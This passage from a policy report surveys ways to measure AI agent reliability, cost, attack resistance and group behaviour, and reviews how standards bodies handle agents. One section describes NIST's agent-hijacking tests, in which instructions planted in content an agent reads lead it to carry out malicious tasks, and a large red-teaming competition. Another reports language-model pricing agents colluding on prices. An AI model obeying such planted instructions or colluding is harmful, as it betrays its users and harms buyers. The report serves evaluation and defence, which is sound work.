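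*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics that separate reliability from ability. One of them, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. On a single task, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its failure is predictable and a company can avoid giving it that task. Other metrics cover whether an agent copes with reworded instructions or broken tools, and whether its confidence matches its results. The paper leaves safety violations out of the overall score because an average could hide a catastrophe that an agent causes 1% of the time.

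In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the gap may have changed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between how often recent models can answer correctly and how often they do so consistently. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the rate of consistent success was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the rate of solving a family at least once.

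Each family in the exam starts from a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The exam also leaves out tools and longer tasks so that the scores reflect the model alone. A tester could still adapt the design for agents by writing four versions of the laptop request, with the budget before tax in one and after tax in another, and counting an agent as reliable only if it handles all four every time.

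### Errors in the test itself

Errors in an answer key affect some measures more than others. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), members of Rabanser's team report that grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, because agents that solved a task and were sure of their answer lost points when the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

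Others have since corrected parts of τ-bench. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts it to Southeast Asian languages, uses the corrected retail and airline tasks but the original telephone-company tasks, because nobody had updated them. It also uses one AI model to play the customer and another to judge some of the answers. A τ-bench score is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the version of the tasks and the names of both models. The same would apply to a test of the laptop buyer's agents, because one model playing the supplier might mention the tax without being asked while another might not.

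*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, comes close to the kind of reporting a standard could require. It gives the average success rate over five runs with a 95% interval, the share of tasks solved in all five, and the average running time. It also states that the interval covers variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, so the interval shouldn't be read as an estimate for other business software.

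### Cost and task length

An agent's cost is easy to measure but hard to compare. If an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs about $0.63 on average. If the model's provider halves its prices, that figure halves too, although the agent hasn't changed. A standard could address this by also requiring reports of the amount of text processed, the number of tool calls and the running time.

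Cost per success is calculated from cost and success rate, which are both uncertain. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated eight agent set-ups three times each without changing anything. Success rates varied by 0.9 to 4 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and cost per success generally varied more than cost alone, in one case about three and a half times as much. Repeating everything three times would have cost about $7,500, so the researchers repeated only part of the study. A small company might struggle to pay for the repetitions that a careful standard would require.

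The AI evaluation organisation METR has developed a newer measure, the length of task that an agent can complete. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then fit a curve to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model long since replaced, could handle tasks of about 50 minutes at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

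METR's measure is clearly defined and works across many models, but it needs reliable data on how long people take to do each task, which becomes expensive to collect as tasks get longer. Most of METR's tasks involved software, and an agent that can finish a day's programming might still fail at a ten-minute negotiation. A standard should therefore specify the type of work as well as the task length.

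### An attack rate depends on the attacker

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets an agent to do something harmful. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment from January 2025 that shows how much this rate depends on the test.

NIST used AgentDojo, an open-source test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and something the agent reads while working contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to these attacks.

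The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A supplier that advertised the 11% figure would have reported a genuine measurement, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

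Repeated tries also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance, 25 tries would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder for attackers than others. NIST recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the harm differs so much. One task was to send a harmless email, and another was to steal files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

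NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises more recent evidence from a public competition. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. With an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, a success was likely even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked. The number of successful attacks is more informative. It differed sharply between models and did not consistently track their general ability.

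Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test made up only of attacks that worked on weak models would therefore make a more resistant model look safer than it is.

Standards for safes offer a possible solution. UL, an American testing organisation, rates some safes by whether specialists with specified tools can break in within 15 or 30 minutes of working time. A standard for agents could similarly specify the attackers' skills, their access to the agent, the time they have and the number of tries. It could also require every agent to resist a fixed set of known attacks, as a minimum. The result would be less repeatable than a gold assay, since one team of attackers may be more inventive than another, but more useful than a percentage reported without describing the attackers.

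### NIST's guidance and testing platform

NIST addresses many of these problems in AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, and doesn't seem to have published a final version. The draft applies to language models and agent systems, but the announcement doesn't mention groups of agents.

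The Princeton researchers want the final version to treat reliability as a separate goal. They ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents them mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They also point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Both changes would help the laptop buyer, whose payment agent acts without anyone checking its work.

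The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the United States and the European Union, published related advice in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to define what they want to measure, justify the link between the test and real use, and compare automated grades with human ones on a sample. It recommends always scoring outputs the same way, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to other work, including AI 800-2 and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues.

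NIST has also begun running tests itself. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 24, 2026) describes a platform that tests models on data their developers have never seen. This prevents developers from training a model on the answers, which is hard to rule out with a public test. NIST plans to publish the scores of each model by name, with measures of uncertainty.

The platform started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum computing research), assessing variants in human genes, and recognising public safety events in video. None involves a group of agents. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. A hidden set of purchasing tasks with simulated suppliers would be a valuable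 addition. Agents would be harder to test this way than models that label videos, because NIST would have to run the simulated suppliers as well as store the data.

Companies whose needs don't match any shared test can design their own. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comments until October 6, presents a four-stage method for doing so and explicitly includes agentic systems. The laptop buyer could use this method to build a test around its own spending rules, but the more a company adapts a test, the less its results can be compared with those of other companies.

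NIST may influence international standards more directly through another document, an outline for a standard on AI testing. NIST expects an American committee, INCITS/AI, to decide whether to propose the finished draft to SC 42. The outline describes a general framework and avoids prescribing particular test methods because they are changing so fast. It could therefore help testers use the same terms without giving them a common test for agents.

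### Measurement standards at ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers the performance of machine learning systems that sort things into classes. It fits one part of the laptop purchase well, the checking of invoices. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 invoices, of which 50 are false. It flags 60, and 40 of those are false. Its accuracy is 97%, only two percentage points higher than that of an agent that never flags anything. Two other measures are more informative. The agent found 80% of the false invoices (its *recall*), and 67% of its warnings were correct (its *precision*). TS 4213 describes such measures and how to compare systems fairly.

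A whole purchase doesn't fit this pattern, because the agent takes many steps and can fail in many ways. The laboratory could classify each completed purchase as correct or incorrect, but it would need a separate method to create the purchases and run the other agents.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a *quality model*, a list of properties that an AI system should have. It extends a general software quality model with properties such as robustness, transparency and *intervenability*, the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm. It doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluating a system against the model.

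Intervenability could become a useful measure for groups of agents. A tester could tell the buyer's purchasing agent to stop and measure how long the last of its sub-agents takes to stop acting. This would detect a quote-gathering agent that keeps negotiating after its orchestrator has shut down. Someone would still have to specify the workload and an acceptable stopping time. A provider would have to do the same to use the result in a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

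### Measures for groups

The simplest group measure, from the Berkeley profile, compares a group's success rate with the rate predicted from its separate parts. Suppose the predicted rate is 94%, but only 85 of 100 test purchases succeed. The 95% interval for that result runs from 77% to 91%, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, and it works only if the testers use the same tasks for the parts and the whole. But it needs no new mathematics, and any laboratory with the same agents could repeat it.

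*Coordination benchmarks* also try to measure how well agents work together. MultiAgentBench (Zhu et al., 2025) covers tasks such as joint research, coding, bargaining and the party game Werewolf. It counts the milestones a group reaches and uses a language model to grade communication and planning. In the research tasks, groups whose agents could all talk to one another did best. Kim and colleagues later found that the best arrangement depended heavily on the task, so that ranking probably doesn't hold in general. The milestone counts are closer to a standard than the communication grades, since a group can communicate well and still fail its task.

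Kim and colleagues measured *error amplification* across nine models, but only in one study. The measure doesn't yet predict whether a system completes its task, so standards shouldn't use it.

The *spread of a fault* is easier to interpret. A tester could plant a false price in the quote-gathering agent's report in 100 test purchases and count how often each later agent acts on it. If the purchasing agent approves 60 of them and the payment agent pays 45, the purchasing agent stopped 40% of the faults and the payment agent stopped a quarter of the rest. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar method for single agents, dividing the success rate with broken tools by the normal success rate. The result depends on which fault the tester plants. Agents that catch a false price of $12 may miss one of $1,200 that leaves out tax, and no standards body has agreed on a set of faults to plant.

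*Loss of diversity* matters when agents check one another. Suppose two agents examine 1,000 false invoices and each misses 50. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only two or three of the same invoices. If they both miss 20 of the same invoices, the second agent catches only 30 of the first agent's misses, instead of 47 or 48. This group property has the broadest evidence because of an evaluation of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite, although most of that evidence comes from models answering questions separately. A standard would also have to subtract the agreement expected by chance, which depends on the number of possible answers. On a question with three wrong options, two models that err at random will choose the same one a third of the time.

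*Collusion* has a fairly well-established measure in economics. In a simulated market, researchers can calculate the profit that sellers would make if they competed and the profit they would make as a single monopoly. The index is:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the three suppliers would earn $100,000 under competition and $200,000 as a monopoly, and they actually earn $160,000, the index is 0.6. Calvano and colleagues used this index in 2020 for simple learning programs, which reached prices above the competitive level. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on language models did too, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions could substantially change the result. The index is much harder to calculate for a real laptop market than for a simulation, because nobody knows the exact competitive profit.

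Measuring any of these properties in live systems requires records of what passes between agents. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026) describes early research on automated tools that would check agents' outputs and make them traceable. These tools could eventually help testers compare laboratory results with failures in live systems, though any tool that is itself an AI model would also need testing.

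The table rates each measure by how soon a standards body could write a test method for it. "Ready" applies to performance on a named test set. A buyer still has to judge how closely that set resembles its own purchases.

| Metric | Status | Main thing a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Ready | The version of the test, the set-up and how to calculate the interval |
| Repeated success (pass^k) | Ready | The value of *k*, the formula and the number of attempts |
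| Cost and running time | Usable with conditions | Prices on a fixed date, computing equipment and what to count |
| Length of task completed | Usable with conditions | The type of work, human times and the required success rate |
| Attack success rate | Usable with conditions | The attackers' skills, access, time and number of tries |
| Success of the whole group compared with its parts | Usable with conditions | Matching tasks and fixed versions of outside agents |
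| Shared errors (loss of diversity) | Usable with conditions | Common test cases and a correction for chance agreement |
| Coordination scores | Research | Whether the scores predict success on other tasks |
| Error amplification | Research | A definition that other teams can reproduce and that predicts failure |
| Spread of a planted fault | Research | A representative set of faults and places to plant them |
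| Collusion | Research | A competitive baseline and the wording of agents' instructions |

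## Can formal standards keep pace, and who coordinates the bodies?

Agent software changes faster than most formal standards. Shorter ballot periods help when a standard is delayed because people disagree about what to write, but not when nobody yet knows what works.

### Three documents compared

| Document | Start | Text open for outside testing or comment | Finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
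| MCP, version of July 2026 | November 25, 2025 (previous version) | May 21, 2026 | July 28, 2026 | 8 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | August 26, 2020 | November 9, 2022 | December 18, 2023 | 40 months |
| EN 18286, quality management for the AI Act | May 2023 (European Commission's request) | October 30, 2025 | October 14, 2026 (citation in the Official Journal) | 41 months |

The comparison is a little unfair to the formal bodies, because MCP's eight months produced a revision and the other two documents were new.

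MCP has had five versions since November 2024, and its maintainers have given developers more and more time to test each one. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) allowed 14 days for testing the November 2025 version. According to Reyes's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (2026), the maintainers froze the text of the July version ten weeks before release, so testing took up about 28% of the eight months between the two versions. Model Context Protocol's new schedule requires every accepted change to be final two and a half months before release, and a proposal that isn't ready waits for the next version.

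ISO/IEC 42001 took 26 months to reach the draft stage and another 13 to reach publication, based on the dates in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. National bodies voted on whether to accept the text, but ISO's procedure doesn't require any company to try out the requirements first.

EN 18286 followed a similar pattern. Its final vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. The Official Journal cited it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A provider that follows it can now benefit from a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management duty. About 70% of the 41 months had passed before the public enquiry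 began, based on the start date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

Committees could finish both documents without much evidence about agents because both mainly regulate an organisation's processes. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, acknowledged in a report covered by Euronews (2025) that this focus makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A tax field in a price quote needs agreement but almost no research, while a test method for collusion among sales agents would need research that no voting schedule can speed up.

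Adoption can add delay even when a standard needs no further drafting or research. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on March 13, 2026, 27 months after its international publication. According to the endorsement notice in the European edition, CEN and CENELEC made no changes to the text.

### Shorter routes and what they cost

A Technical Specification skips the enquiry vote. IEC's committee on industrial automation, TC 65, proposed one called *Agents in industrial automation – Part 2: Use Cases* in July. The ballot on whether to start ran for 12 weeks, until October 23, according to that month's ISO coordination list. Skipping the enquiry vote saves time later, but countries that don't participate in the committee lose their vote at that stage.

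ISO and IEC can also adopt an outside specification. In 2021 they adopted the Linux Foundation's SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, as ISO/IEC 5962. The SPDX project released version 2.3 the following year, while the ISO text stayed at version 2.2.1. If MCP took this route, its ISO edition could fall behind within six months.

National bodies may also have too little time to review a text they didn't help write. In 2007, they voted on the specification of about 6,000 pages for Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. They submitted more than 3,500 comments, and a meeting in 2008 had five days to deal with them. The format passed, and four countries appealed.

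An amendment changes only part of an existing standard. On July 14, 2026, ITU-T approved an amendment to X.510, which covers secure communication protocols, and a third set of corrections to the current edition of X.509. X.509 dates from 1988 and defines the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Amending such a standard is much quicker than replacing it, but reviewers concentrate on the changes, so an old design can survive for decades without anyone reconsidering it.

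Regulators can bypass formal bodies by citing a consortium's document. In 2017, a US rule on accessible technology required federal websites to meet version 2.0 of the W3C's accessibility guidelines. W3C released version 2.1 in 2018 and version 2.2 in 2023, but neither release changed the federal rule. Citing a particular version gives companies fixed requirements to meet, and it also gives legal force to a text that national delegations never voted on.

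Europe has also shortened its process. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. The measures drop the final vote on some drafts and allow small groups of already active experts to finish the text. Skipping the vote removes a safeguard, because it is a national body's last chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. Newcomers also have little chance of joining the small groups.

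Two weeks earlier, CEN and CENELEC had paused new AI proposals that weren't part of the Commission's request until the requested standards completed their public enquiry. None of the requested standards is specific to agents, so Europe sped up its general AI standards partly by putting off any new project on agents.

### How the bodies coordinate

The most common formal link is a *liaison*, which lets one organisation receive another's drafts, attend its meetings and comment, usually without a vote. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 record of the May 2026 plenary lists Ecma International, ITU-T and the European Commission among the liaison organisations and outside submitters. The Linux Foundation isn't on that list, so apparently nobody represented the most widely used agent protocols at the meeting that sets priorities for ISO and IEC's joint computing standards, though a subcommittee may have its own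 contacts with the foundation.

International and European bodies have closer arrangements. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 lets either ISO or CEN lead a project, with both then voting in parallel on the same text. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does much the same for IEC and CENELEC, with a strong preference for starting at IEC. These agreements prevent duplicate standards, but a joint text has to satisfy both sides. Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that Europe's own quality management draft reached the enquiry stage before the joint draft on event logging, ISO/IEC 24970, although the logging draft had already reached consensus.

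ISO, IEC and ITU exchange monthly lists of new projects. In 2025 they also opened a shared database of AI standards and held a summit on AI standards in Seoul. These help people find existing work, but nobody has the authority to make two committees merge their projects. Gaps in coordination are visible in the July list, where the entry for IEC's industrial agents project names the ISO/IEC subcommittee on the internet of things as interested, but not SC 42, the AI subcommittee. Similarly, ITU-T's new report on communication networks for agents lists four groups to liaise with, but not SC 42 or SG21, the ITU-T group that writes its general agent standards.

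One result is conflicting definitions. A thermostat would be an agent under ISO/IEC 22989 but not under the definition used by ITU-T's security group, and their definitions of "autonomous" also differ. Protocols differ on tasks too, since a task can end in a refusal under A2A but not under MCP's extension. If a laptop buyer's contract says "complete the task or report why not", the buyer might therefore get different records from two suppliers whose software conforms to different protocols.

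ISO, IEC and ITU-T have avoided this before with X.509, a common text that they publish under two numbers. They could do the same for a short vocabulary of agent terms. In May, JTC 1 set up a group to make the case for a process that would identify committees with a "horizontal function", whose work serves many other committees. Giving SC 42 that role for AI terms would be a sensible start, though it wouldn't bind the consortia.

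### Who takes part and who pays

Large companies have an advantage in every kind of standards body because they can pay people to attend. An expert who gives half a day a week to a 40-month project spends about 87 working days on it, not counting travel. Losing that much time might force a company with ten employees to give up a product but would hardly affect one with 50,000.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that people representing corporate interests made up 56% of the experts in France's national AI standards group, 50% in the UK's and 58% in the Netherlands', Euronews reported. European Commission (2025) accepted that industry made up the majority in JTC 21, which then had more than 200 registered experts, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also pointed to StandICT, a programme that pays for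 some experts to take part.

The Commission's position has some merit, since people who build agents know how they fail. But the AI Act's standards also involve decisions about fundamental rights, such as how much discrimination a test should tolerate, and engineers have no special authority on those. The European Ombudsman wrote, when opening an inquiry, that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The inquiry arose from a complaint that the public can't see who the experts represent or read the minutes of their meetings.

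The European Commission replied that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. Its digital department had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. That makes it hard for the Commission to judge whether the committee is balanced, even though it requires CEN and CENELEC to report on representation every six months. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

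Civil society has some influence. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. But people who didn't help write a standard usually have to pay to read it. DIN (2026) sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. Euronews (2024) reported that in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. Free access would help small companies and researchers, but standards bodies fund part of their work with these sales.

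Taking part in MCP costs much less. Its specification is free, and anyone can bring an unfinished idea to a working group. The core maintainers decide which proposals go into a release, so a small company can easily share its ideas but has no vote on them. At ISO and IEC, it can at least try to persuade its national body, if its country takes part. Delegations from 25 participating countries attended the May plenary, and only two were from Africa.

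### American and Chinese strategies

The page for NIST's agent initiative lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims, along with industry-led standards and leadership in international bodies. The United States already has a strong position without winning any votes at ISO, because American companies created both MCP and A2A. Talk of dominance could weaken that position by giving other governments a reason to prefer a protocol that no single country controls.

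China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, puts more emphasis on formal international bodies. It supports developing AI standards through ISO, IEC and ITU, with a role for industry. Chinese companies backed ITU-T's standard on agent interoperability, and China hosted JTC 1's November 2025 plenary in Chengdu (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

The two strategies overlap in practice. NIST works with international bodies as well as industry, and Huawei belongs to the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A. Companies have a strong commercial interest in connecting agents across borders, so a complete split seems unlikely. Separate rules for identity seem more plausible, because governments may disagree about whose credentials to trust.

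### Wait or act now?

MCP's history is good evidence for waiting to standardise. A committee that adopted the November 2025 version would have standardised the sessions that the maintainers removed eight months later, along with an experimental design for long jobs that they have since reworked. They also marked three other features for removal. They learned much of this from companies running MCP on a large scale, which no committee could have done in advance.

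But the longer standards bodies wait, the more companies adopt MCP, and each adoption makes the next breaking change harder. Late standards can also delay legal protections. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those that protect job applicants, cites the delayed preparation of standards among its reasons.

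Wi-Fi shows how an early standard can go wrong. The 1997 standard included an encryption method called WEP, which had received little review from outside cryptographers. In 2001, researchers published a practical way to recover its keys. An industry consortium introduced a stopgap in 2003 that had to run on existing equipment, and IEEE didn't finish a full replacement until 2004. Many businesses kept using WEP. In 2005, thieves got into the retailer TJX's network through a shop's weakly protected Wi-Fi and eventually stole data on at least 45 million payment cards.

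A feature left out of a standard can be hard to add later. Email's 1982 standard, for example, had no way to verify a sender. Engineers standardised a signature method in 2007, but requiring it immediately would have blocked legitimate mail. Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to use it only in 2024.

WEP needed better review more than it needed a later date, and better review might also have prevented some of MCP's problems, so neither case supports simply waiting. Nick Cooper, an MCP core maintainer, says in the protocol's release announcement that it now incorporates "lessons from decades of web protocol design". Most of those lessons were available in 2024, and web engineers could have applied them then, before so many companies depended on the protocol.

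The case for acting now is more convincing for parts that are hard to add later and don't depend on unsettled research, such as a verified sender, a record of who delegated authority, and a label that distinguishes an offer from an acceptance. A standard can require a place for each of these while letting companies replace the method behind it, as they had to with WEP. There is more reason to wait before setting pass marks for how agents behave as a group. A poor test for collusion could reassure buyers for years, and suppliers whose agents had passed would have reason to defend it.
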